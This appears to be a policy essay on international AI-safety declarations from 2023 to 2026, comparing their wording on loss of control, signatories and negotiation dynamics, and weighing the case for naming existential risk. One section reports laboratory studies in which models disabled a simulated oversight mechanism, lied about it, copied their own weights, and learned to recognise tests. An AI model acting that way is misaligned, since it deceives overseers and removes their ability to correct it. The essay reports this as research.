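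The signatories list the earlier work they are building on. In the Government of the Netherlands version, the list includes the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments from Seoul, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, the Security Council briefing and the Call. It omits the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi summit and France's own 2025 summit. The drafters chose meetings that produced requests to developers or dealt with security, and left out the two summits whose declarations said least about either.

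"Loss of control" appears in the first of three commitments, in which policy makers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

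The second phrase is more direct than anything in the earlier declarations. At Bletchley, governments went no further than "unintended issues of control". The new wording gives both the outcome that safety researchers fear and a cause, a model whose goals differ from those people intended. It does not indicate scale. The signatories' closest wording to "catastrophic" is "large-scale damages", in a passage about legal liability.

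They also treat such failures as events that will recur and should be recorded. The third commitment refers to "AI control incidents" alongside cyber incidents, and recognises the value of a common way to classify and report both. Loss of control had been a roundtable topic in 2023, but by late 2026 the signatories hoped to make it a category in incident reports.

Most of the promises come with a limit:

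| Subject | What the signatories say | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to pause or shut down a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Safety standards | Strict compliance throughout a model's life | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
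| Results of evaluations | Publication in a standard format and a public repository | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Serious incidents | Sharing timely information has value | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Liability | Legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | Policy makers recognise the need but promise no law |
| Open models | Removing a model's safeguards is a risk that matters | Developers acknowledge it but promise no particular measure |
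| Whistleblowers | Policy makers will offer secure, confidential channels | Concerns must have "reasonable grounds" |

The promise on shutdown goes furthest beyond the earlier texts. It covers training and internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened and which the Seoul ministers had left out. The promise applies only to models running "within their control". That limit is reasonable for companies such as Mistral that publish their models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. But it also excludes a model that has copied itself to outside machines, the case in which a shutdown would matter most.

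How much the promise to comply with safety standards requires of a company depends on the standards, and it requires nothing where a national authority has set none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The whistleblower promise is firmer because governments make it about their own conduct and can carry it out without anyone else's agreement.

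The Paris declaration replaced the Call's international institution with a possible cooperation mechanism of undecided scope and dropped its capability thresholds. As Stanciuc reported, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. A developer that found dangerous behaviour in a model would have promised to disclose known risks and have a switch ready, but not to use the switch at any agreed point.

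### Six governments or nine

The official lists of signatories to this text also conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Both governments write that everyone they list signed on Monday 9 November.

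The Dutch list is probably the later one. The Canadian government last edited its page that evening, noting that the text was open to new endorsements and "being updated", and the Dutch government published its own the next morning. Late additions would explain the three extra states but not the absence of Sakana AI, which may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake.

The wording also differs slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French presidency's and Dutch government's versions also list "verification", which seems to be a late addition. The word is significant in arms control, where it means checking that the other side keeps its promises. Here it appears in a summary of the day's discussions, which does not oblige anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors.

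The Canadian list also includes four organisations under the heading of civil society: Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. AI Safety Connect's co-founder had complained in New Delhi that the word "safety" kept being left out of summit titles, and this summit's title included it. Google, Meta and China did not sign, so the declaration lacked both leading AI powers and one of the three companies with the strongest models.

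If the Dutch list is right, Britain accepted a text in November with security in the title and several passages on how to govern frontier models, subjects it had found lacking in the first Paris statement. Three days later, Britain published the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an agreement to work more closely on subjects including AI security and international governance.

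### "Potential existential risks", in a text without governments

On 4 December, the word that governments had avoided since Bletchley appeared in principles that emerged from a meeting with King Charles III. The King had invited about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September. He told them that people were seeking reassurance "that we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls" (Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*). The executives made no public commitments that day.

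The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants. Under these principles, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), developers must address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". The principles also call for human control because the "stakes are ultimate", which makes it harder than usual to read "existential" in Kamala Harris's sense of a disaster for one person.

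Other principles would have fit the summits in Paris in 2025 or New Delhi. The Next Web's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work and wider access to education. The summit's document describes AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Its contributors evidently thought one document could address both development and extinction.

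Participants could be frank partly because the text requires so little. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles are meant to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people took part, not as signatories. People from government also contributed, but no government had to defend the wording to another.

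The idea was not new to the industry either, since some of its leaders had signed the much starker extinction statement in 2023. Demis Hassabis and Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, both described work that the principles leave to others. Hassabis used the occasion to ask for "an order of magnitude more resources and talent" for research on safety and security, and warned that the time available was shrinking. Lazar said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and making sure people can intervene when something goes wrong.

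### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point". He feared that it could escape human control "with potentially significant consequences for harm". According to ABC News, he hopes that leaders will ratify the agreement at their summit in Manchester.

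"Ratify" suggests a treaty, but the G20 has no procedure for making one, so another declaration is more likely. Burnham also called the danger "significant", which is weaker than "catastrophic", the word in the text his predecessor Rishi Sunak obtained at Bletchley. But he said plainly that AI might escape human control, which the Bletchley governments had not done.

The G20 would bring back countries that did not sign the autumn texts. According to the signatory lists from September and November, eight of its 19 member countries had signed the Call, the Paris declaration or both, but the United States, China, India and Russia had signed neither. The G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, so Burnham will need the agreement of the US president, who told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

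## What decides whether the wording survives negotiation

In a body that works by consensus, such as the G20, any member can block a sentence it dislikes. The main texts since 2023 came from groups of very different sizes, with and without the United States and China. Comparing them gives some idea of when governments will sign a warning about AI.

### The six texts side by side

| Text | Endorsers | US | China | existential | catastrophic | severe | control | risk | safety |
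|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Seoul ministerial, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
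| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries, European Commission | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 countries, 9 companies | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 4 |

The word counts include headings but leave out titles and lists of signatories, and "risks" counts as "risk".

Raw word counts can mislead. The Seoul ministers never used "control", yet they described models that evade human oversight, which is much the same danger. In the Paris text of November 2026, only two of the four uses of "control" concern AI systems that people can no longer control. Another is in the title of the Call, and the last limits which models a developer promises to be able to shut down. Length also matters, since the Call uses "risk" five times in about 240 words, while the Paris statement of 2025 uses it once in 799.

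The endorser counts are less certain than the word counts because several lists changed after publication. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text, four fewer than India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists. The right figure for Paris in 2025 is probably 58 states, the number named in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, which omits the duplicate entry for Estonia in the summit's own list.

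Canada and the Netherlands signed all six texts. Of the 20 countries behind the Call, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier. Governments often sign texts that are weaker or stronger than they would have written themselves. This is a simpler explanation for the overlap than a change of mind over the summer, though some governments may have changed theirs. The result therefore depends more on what governments will accept than on what they would prefer.

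### The least willing party sets the limit

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious programme" in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of how states managed fishing in the northeast Atlantic. Under this law, if a measure needs the agreement of every significant party and the parties judge it purely on its own merits, they will adopt only as much as the least enthusiastic party accepts.

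Suppose five states are negotiating a sentence about the dangers of AI. On a scale of strength, 0 means that the text does not mention danger and 10 means that it plainly warns of human extinction. Each state will sign anything up to its own limit:

- State A accepts wording up to 9.
- State B accepts wording up to 8.
- State C accepts wording up to 7.
- State D accepts wording up to 6.
- State E accepts wording up to 2.

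If all five states must agree, the sentence can have a strength of at most 2, the lowest of their limits. That maximum would still be 2 if A were willing to go to 10. If E leaves, the maximum rises to 6, although no state has changed its position. If A leaves instead, it stays at 2. Adding a sixth state can lower the maximum but never raise it.

The law gives an upper limit on the wording's strength, and the actual text may be much weaker. If the host drafts a sentence of strength 1, it will stay at 1 unless somebody works to strengthen it. Some states may also have a minimum. If B refused to sign anything weaker than 4, no sentence would suit both B and E, and the group would lose one of them. Britain's stated reasons for not signing in Paris in 2025 implied such a minimum, though its endorsement of the New Delhi text suggests it was not very firm.

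Each of Underdal's conditions suggests a way around the limit. Organisers can proceed without a reluctant party's agreement, as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley, when a smaller group without China discussed testing. They can also offer something in return for accepting a sentence, so that the parties don't judge it on its merits alone. State E might accept a strength of 5 if the others promised it cheap access to computing power. The Call's promise not to widen the gap between countries may have worked a little like this, though it required almost nothing of the sponsors.

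A single scale also obscures the difference between how grave a danger the signatories describe and how much they promise to do about it. The Bletchley Declaration describes a graver danger than the Call but promises less action. A government that worries more about obligations than alarming language can sign a text containing "catastrophic" if the word creates no obligations. That probably explains how both the United States and China could accept the strongest adjective in any of the six texts.

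### Many signatures or strong content

Underdal's law implies a trade-off between breadth, the number of parties to an agreement, and depth, how much it asks of them. With the same five states, an organiser could give up the least willing ones one at a time. Suppose that 80% of the world's frontier AI development takes place in E and 5% in each of the others:

| Who signs | Strongest wording all accept | Strength × number of states | Strength × percentage of frontier development |
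|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 24 | 120 |
| A, B, C | 7 | 21 | 105 |
| A, B | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| A alone | 9 | 9 | 45 |

Letting E go and keeping the rest is the best choice if every signature counts equally. But if signatures are weighted by how much frontier model development takes place in each country, the weak text with E beats every stronger text without E. Nobody can really measure a declaration this way, but the example shows the difficulty facing the middle powers behind the Call, which wrote a more demanding text without the two countries whose companies lead the field.

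The calculation also assumes that a sentence of strength 2 does some good. If wording below 3 changes nobody's behaviour, E's signature on it is worth nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a similar doubt about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states may comply so faithfully because many agreements require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

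Michael Gilligan questioned whether the trade-off is inevitable in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). He argued that it arises when an agreement holds every member to the same policy, and can disappear when members may take on different obligations. The Bletchley governments allowed for such differences, recognising in the UK government's text of the declaration that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This flexibility helps keep reluctant states in, but it would help a deep agreement only if the more willing states wrote down firmer duties for themselves, and none did at Bletchley.

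Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a specialist on the summits, favored depth after the Paris summit and proposed a separate channel for the few countries with the most advanced AI. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India valued the breadth of the New Delhi summit because it gave countries that build no frontier models a part in the discussion.

### Five explanations and the awkward cases

Observers usually attribute changes in wording to the host's agenda, the number of endorsers, the American position, the presence of developers, or recent incidents. To compare these explanations, it helps to count a text as containing a warning if it names catastrophic harm, severe risks from frontier models, or the need to keep AI under human control.

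| Text | Contains a warning | Sponsors wanted one | Fewer than 30 states | US signed | AI companies signed | After the July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris 2025 | No | No | No | No | Hugging Face | No |
| New Delhi | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Call for Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
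| Paris, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

**The American position** explains less than its news coverage suggests. Two of the three texts that the United States signed contain a warning, as do two of the three it did not sign. The change of president explains more than whether the United States signed. The Biden administration endorsed both Bletchley and Seoul. Under Trump, the United States has stayed out of all three texts that contain the word "risk" and joined the only one that does not. This pattern somewhat overstates the importance of the word, because the reported American objections to the 2025 Paris statement concerned the environment, diversity and the UN. The American position helps more in predicting which texts the United States will sign than what other governments will write.

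The Paris summit of 2025 is consistent with Underdal's law, even though the text did not become any stronger after an unwilling party left. A departure only makes a stronger text possible, and the remaining governments still have to negotiate one. The Council of the EU had already circulated the statement on 7 February as the one "to be adopted", with a "minor update in the title". When the United States declined to sign four days later, the other governments had a finished text and a host who had never wanted the warning.

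China's position is harder to explain. It accepted "catastrophic" in 2023 but stayed out of the Seoul ministerial statement, the Call and the second Paris text. Those three refer to capability thresholds, outside evaluation or both, while the three texts China endorsed do not provide for outsiders to examine models. Chinese officials may therefore object more to inspection than to alarming language. Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI should always be under human control, which is consistent with this explanation. But China has not said publicly why it stayed out, and it may just dislike signing texts that others have drafted.

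**Developers' presence** has not kept warnings out of the declarations. Leading companies sent people to all four summits, and two of the four produced a warning. Of the six texts, only the one that nine companies signed alongside governments contains the phrase "loss of control". The companies' influence, if they had any, is easier to see in what they promised. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, the promise to support independent evaluation has a second qualification, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". One stated purpose of a passage on liability for large-scale damage is "legal certainty" for AI companies.

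The leaders behind the Call had made much firmer demands seven weeks earlier, when no company was a party to the text. These two texts are the closest thing to a comparison with and without developers, and the later one is more explicit about the danger but softer in its demands. The comparison is only suggestive, because the governments and the host also changed. Companies can also leave, and Google and Meta did not sign in November, so those that did were probably the ones most comfortable with the wording.

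**Recent incidents** explain the timing of the autumn texts well. Bletchley fits this explanation less well because no comparable incident preceded it. Politicians in 2023 were reacting to a sudden improvement in chatbots and to the extinction statement. The Call shares some of that background, since the version from the President of the Republic of Finland also refers to warnings from "leading scientists and executives".

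An incident was not enough to get most governments to sign either. Of the 90 states that backed the New Delhi text, 74 had not signed the Call at its launch, although news of the break-in was available to them all. The sponsors may not have approached all of these governments, so the missing signatures are weak evidence that they rejected the message.

**The number of endorsers** fits the presence or absence of a warning in all six texts. Every text with fewer than 30 states contains one, and neither of those with more than 50 does. Underdal's law may explain this, because a larger group is more likely to include a state that will accept only very weak wording. But fewer endorsers did not always mean stronger wording, since the Seoul leaders' declaration had fewer parties than the ministerial statement but was milder.

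The wording can also affect the number of signatures. India, for example, settled its text first and collected most of its endorsers afterwards. A declaration that contains no requests or warnings is easy to join late. Part of the apparent effect of size on wording must therefore come from weak wording attracting more signatories.

**The host's agenda** also fits the table. Inferring what a host wanted from the text it produced would be circular, but there is separate evidence in the blunter British draft of October 2023, Anne Bouverot's explanation of the French plan in July 2024, and India's stated wish to talk about access and development.

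France is the most useful case because the same president hosted both Paris meetings within 21 months, and only the second produced a warning. Nothing fixed about France can explain that difference. A serious incident occurred between the two meetings, and the second group was much smaller. Macron referred to the recent evidence of danger when he presented the November text, which suggests that the incident changed his agenda and that this changed the wording.

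On this evidence, the host has the most say over whether a warning enters the draft, and the least willing signatories limit how blunt it can be in the final text. We can't tell from six texts how much each matters, because both hosts who wanted no warning also wanted a large summit. The G20 in 2027 will be a better test, since it will have a host who wants a warning and several reluctant members. Relations between the US and China, the two most important members, may make a warning harder to agree on than it was in 2023. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide for a policy dialogue in July, describes the two countries as moving apart.

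### How a title becomes a paragraph

A host's agenda shapes a declaration long before anyone negotiates the wording. The organisers choose a title and divide it into themes. Officials and experts then meet in groups by theme, and each group produces something it wants the ministers to mention. Most paragraphs in the full draft therefore have a group that supports them, while nobody is responsible for defending a subject that had no group.

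The Seoul ministerial statement follows this pattern. Its title includes "AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity", and its three main sections have those headings. The version from the AI Seoul Summit has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Five of the eight uses of "severe" are in the safety section, and the other three are in the closing section on future work. If the organisers had left safety out of the title, the ministers could still have discussed severe risks, but the statement would have had no obvious place to mention them.

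In New Delhi, an official who wanted a sentence about loss of control would have had to fit it into the pillar on secure and trusted AI. Even that pillar moved away from the subject when the declaration replaced the word "Safe," used in the working group's title, with "Secure."

A subject that loses its own section in a declaration can be reduced to a word in a list. The Paris statement of 2025 puts "safe" fifth among seven adjectives for the AI its signatories wanted: "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Signatories can include a word in such a list without explaining it or agreeing on a programme of work.

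However, a summit's title does not guarantee what its message will be. On 23 November 2026, a UN Special Summit on AI Safety met in Bridgetown, Barbados. Finland's transport and communications ministry summed up its main message as the need for human-centric, well-governed AI whose benefits are shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. That message is similar to New Delhi's, even though this summit had "safety" in its title and met only four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, did say that the summit had heeded the Call. This is one ministry's account, and another delegation might have emphasized something else.

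### "Security" for "safety"

When two governments cannot agree on a word, negotiators often look for another that each can interpret in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. The change from "safety" to "security" is the clearest example in the AI texts. In Seoul, ministers used the phrase "safety and security" four times. The New Delhi declaration uses "security" twice but never mentions "safety". MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, drew the same contrast between Bletchley and New Delhi.

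The substitution suited several governments. Michael Kratsios had just attacked the summits' focus on safety, but no American official was likely to object to security, and Britain had already made the same change in the name of its own institute. Other phrases leave similar room:

| Phrase | One way to read it | Another way to read it |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" (New Delhi) | Pass laws that companies can live with | Pass no new laws |
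| "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" (Paris, November 2026) | Give developers definite legal duties | Replace many sets of rules with fewer, simpler ones |

Names of institutions change in the same way. The Seoul ministers gave "AI safety institutes" a central role. The network those institutes formed appears in the November 2026 text as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network can still test for loss of control, and the new name makes it more comfortable for a government that dislikes the word "safety" to take part.

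When negotiators replace the wording of a warning, the new wording may keep its substance or lose it. The Seoul ministers avoided "loss of control", but they listed ways a model might evade oversight, and an evaluator could design an experiment for each. In New Delhi, governments promised to keep studying "potential security aspects", a phrase too vague to test. That vagueness also gave ninety states very little to disagree about.

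## The argument for naming existential risk

None of the six texts contains the word "existential", and "catastrophic" has not reappeared in any of them since Bletchley. FLI, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio have each made part of the case for being more explicit. Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction.
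2. Competing developers and states will not slow down alone.
3. Governments prepare only for dangers they have acknowledged.
4. Governments should therefore name this danger in their declarations.

Bengio and his co-authors defend the first premise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), writing that losing control of AI could end in extinction, though opinions on the probability vary. In support of the second, Russell told the news agency AFP during the New Delhi summit that the head of every leading AI company wants to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. He called leaving the matter to the companies "a total dereliction of duty" by governments, as reported in NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026).

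The third premise comes mainly from FLI, although nobody there puts it so strictly. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, argued in 2025 that leaders can act on a disaster that has never happened if they take it seriously. According to The Star, his example was that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on nuclear restraint without first living through a nuclear winter. Mark Brakel, also of FLI, made a related complaint in New Delhi that delegates' private concern about loss of control had not reached the official outcome.

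The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. France set up its equivalent of an AI safety institute a week before hosting a summit whose statement mentioned no catastrophic danger. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that governments are more likely to prepare for a danger once they have acknowledged it. But a government could do that in its own list of national risks. The reason to acknowledge the danger jointly has to come from the second premise, since governments also learn from a joint text what their rivals believe.

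### What scientists agree on

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, contains the most thorough review of the evidence for the first premise. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for a serious loss of control. An AI system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so where it is deployed. A capable system that never resists correction would lack the propensity, and a badly behaved one without access to anything important would lack the opportunity.

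Laboratory experiments have produced early signs of these capabilities. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

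A much simpler experiment shows how a system can acquire a goal that nobody intended. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The mistake was harmless and easy to see, but a similar one would be much harder to notice in a system that could also deceive its operators.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control of this kind. Agents still failed at long tasks and could not complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Their evidence predates December 2025, so it does not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour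 in time.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not endorse any particular wording. However, it warns that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation". It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. This supports preparing under uncertainty, which a government can do without signing a declaration.

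In a foreword to the report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the same month, his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration mentions neither safety nor thresholds.

In April 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and looked for agreement on a narrower subject, research on AI safety. Tegmark told Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the Singapore meeting, covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling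 them in use.

The participants disagreed about how likely a loss of control is. Song and colleagues record that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. All three groups can support better ways of measuring the danger. Governments could likewise agree in a declaration that a danger deserves study without agreeing on its probability.

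Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that AI behaviour that undermines control had by then become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". It also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This somewhat weakens the case for naming the risk, since a company that neglects known safeguards may need a penalty more than a warning.

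### Surveys of researchers and the public

Surveys have tried to quantify the first premise, with widely varying results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment.

On one version of the question, 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The typical respondent thought the outcome unlikely, and a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. When organisers put a similar question to the audience before an event at Harvard University, the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and their question included the word "unimpeded",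 so the two groups are not directly comparable. Still, the tenfold difference between the medians is a reason not to treat either figure as a measurement of the danger.

AI experts aren't necessarily experts on existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Their estimates of P(doom), researchers' slang for the probability of disaster, could therefore be too low. But people often go into safety research because they are already worried, so safety specialists aren't a neutral sample either.

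American public opinion makes it somewhat easier for politicians to use strong words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, pointed out that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

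The subject has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Even a warning that most voters accept may be harder to sign if people come to associate it with one political side.

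### One per cent of eight billion lives

The first premise does not require a high probability of extinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. Multiplying an event's probability by its severity gives the expected loss. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and about eight billion people are alive, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives.

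| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected loss of life |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 5% | 400 million |

These figures are illustrative. The 5% in the last row matches the researchers' median answer, but their question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. A 1% chance spread over a century means an average expected loss of 800,000 lives a year, which rises to 8 million a year if the same chance falls within ten years. The calculation counts only people alive today. Many people who worry about existential risk would also count the future generations who would never be born, which makes the total far larger and more controversial.

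The expected loss measures how much is at stake, but a declaration's value depends on how much it reduces the risk. If naming the risk cut a 1% chance by one part in ten thousand, to 0.9999%, it would save an expected 8,000 lives, a large benefit from one sentence. But if the same sentence persuaded a government that AI was powerful enough to be worth racing for, and the chance rose by one part in ten thousand, the expected loss would grow by 8,000 lives. The arithmetic can't show which effect the sentence would have.

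Critics object that the probability has no firm basis, because advanced AI, unlike aviation, has no long accident record from which to calculate it. Even the scientists who met in Singapore in 2026 called the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Multiplying a small invented probability by a large enough disaster could justify almost anything. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an unimaginably large harm.

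Defenders can answer that a lack of evidence for a 1% probability does not show that the probability is zero. A government that ignores the danger is also relying on an estimate, even if it is unstated. AI differs from the stranger's threat because researchers can observe some of the component behaviours in the laboratory and see whether they become more common. Bengio and colleagues also point out that nuclear engineers and aviation safety experts routinely analyse accidents that have not happened.

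A better reply avoids choosing a probability at all and asks how low it would have to be before a precaution stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life. The programme breaks even when:

probability × 0.1 × 8 billion lives × $1 million = $10 billion

A person has reason to refuse the programme on these grounds only if they are confident that the risk is below 0.00125%, or one chance in 80,000. Someone unsure whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% should support it either way.

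This reply is persuasive for a programme whose effect engineers can estimate. For a declaration, it moves the uncertainty from the probability of disaster to the effect of the words. The "tenth of the risk" in the example is an assumption, just as the 1% was, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a sentence in a communiqué would reduce the risk.

### Why developers might slow down together

A declaration's wording could matter by influencing the race that Russell describes. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause, arguing that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex process of arms control. More than 1,300 people at AI companies have since signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open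 letter asking for tools to control the speed of development, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

Scientific American reported that sceptics read the companies' appeals as business strategy. The call for a pause came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI later complicated Russell's premise by both announcing slowdowns in September without any treaty. But they are only two companies in the industry, and either could reverse its decision if a competitor pulled ahead.

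Whether a declaration could help depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two developers each rate the possible outcomes from 1 to 4, with 4 the best:

| Outcome for one developer | If it prefers safety together | If it prefers to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 3 |
| It races while the other slows | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, each developer will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, and a public statement that both fear the same disaster can help build that trust. In the second column, trust makes matters worse because a developer gains by racing if it expects its rival to slow down, so only inspection and penalties will change its behaviour.

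Russell's account of the company heads fits the first column, and Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" fits the second. Naming existential risk might still matter to someone with Trump's view if it changed the ranking. A leader who believed that even the winner would lose control of the system would no longer see much value in finishing first. For this purpose, a declaration that nobody can win a race to build systems people cannot control is more useful than one that says AI "could cause extinction".

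### The nuclear sentence of 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a sentence of that kind at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, the two sides "agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They also recognised that any conflict between them could have "catastrophic consequences" and promised not to seek military superiority.

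Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Reagan had already used the sentence in public in April 1982, when his government was anxious about the movement against nuclear weapons in the United States and Western Europe. In Geneva, the leader of the other superpower agreed to it in writing, so each government could then quote the other's commitment back to it.

Supporters of the precedent can point to the disarmament efforts that followed. Two months after Geneva, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan nearly agreed to do so, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and the first START treaty on long-range weapons followed in 1991. 19FortyFive's *Quote of the Day By Ronald Reagan* credits the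 Geneva declaration with helping to make both treaties possible.

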